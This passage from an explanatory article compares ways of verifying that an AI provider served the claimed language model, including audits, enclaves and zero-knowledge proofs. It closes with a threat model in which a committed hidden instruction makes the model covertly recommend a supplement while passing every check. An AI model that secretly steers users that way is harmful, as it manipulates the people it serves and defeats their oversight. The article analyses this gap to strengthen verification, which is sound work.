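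Lower temperatures widen the margin again, to a δ of about 0.01 with fp32 at temperature 0.2. Song has not measured the margin for models with around 70 billion parameters.

### Whom the customer has to trust

| Method | What the customer relies on | Does it check token choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility audit, such as CoIn | Evidence from the provider | No |
| Whole model in an enclave | Chip maker and enclave software | Yes, if the sampler runs inside and the provider cannot vary its randomness |
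| AFTUNE | Chip maker and enclave software | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the logits | Cryptography and proof software | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Cryptography and proof software | Yes, within its threshold and rounding margin |

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker but requires other assumptions. Song relies on an unproven assumption about the hash function inside the proofs. A proof checker has verified many of the system's theorems, but Song has not formally shown that they apply to the program that builds the proofs. The argument that the faster version reveals nothing secret is also incomplete.

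A provider could commit from the start to a bad configuration, such as a weak model or a hidden instruction to recommend a vitamin supplement whenever someone asks about sleep. Every reply would be genuine and pass all the checks, and the proof would keep the instruction secret. The provider could not secretly apply the instruction to just one customer, because changing the instruction changes the public identifier. But customers who noticed a new identifier would not learn what the instruction said.
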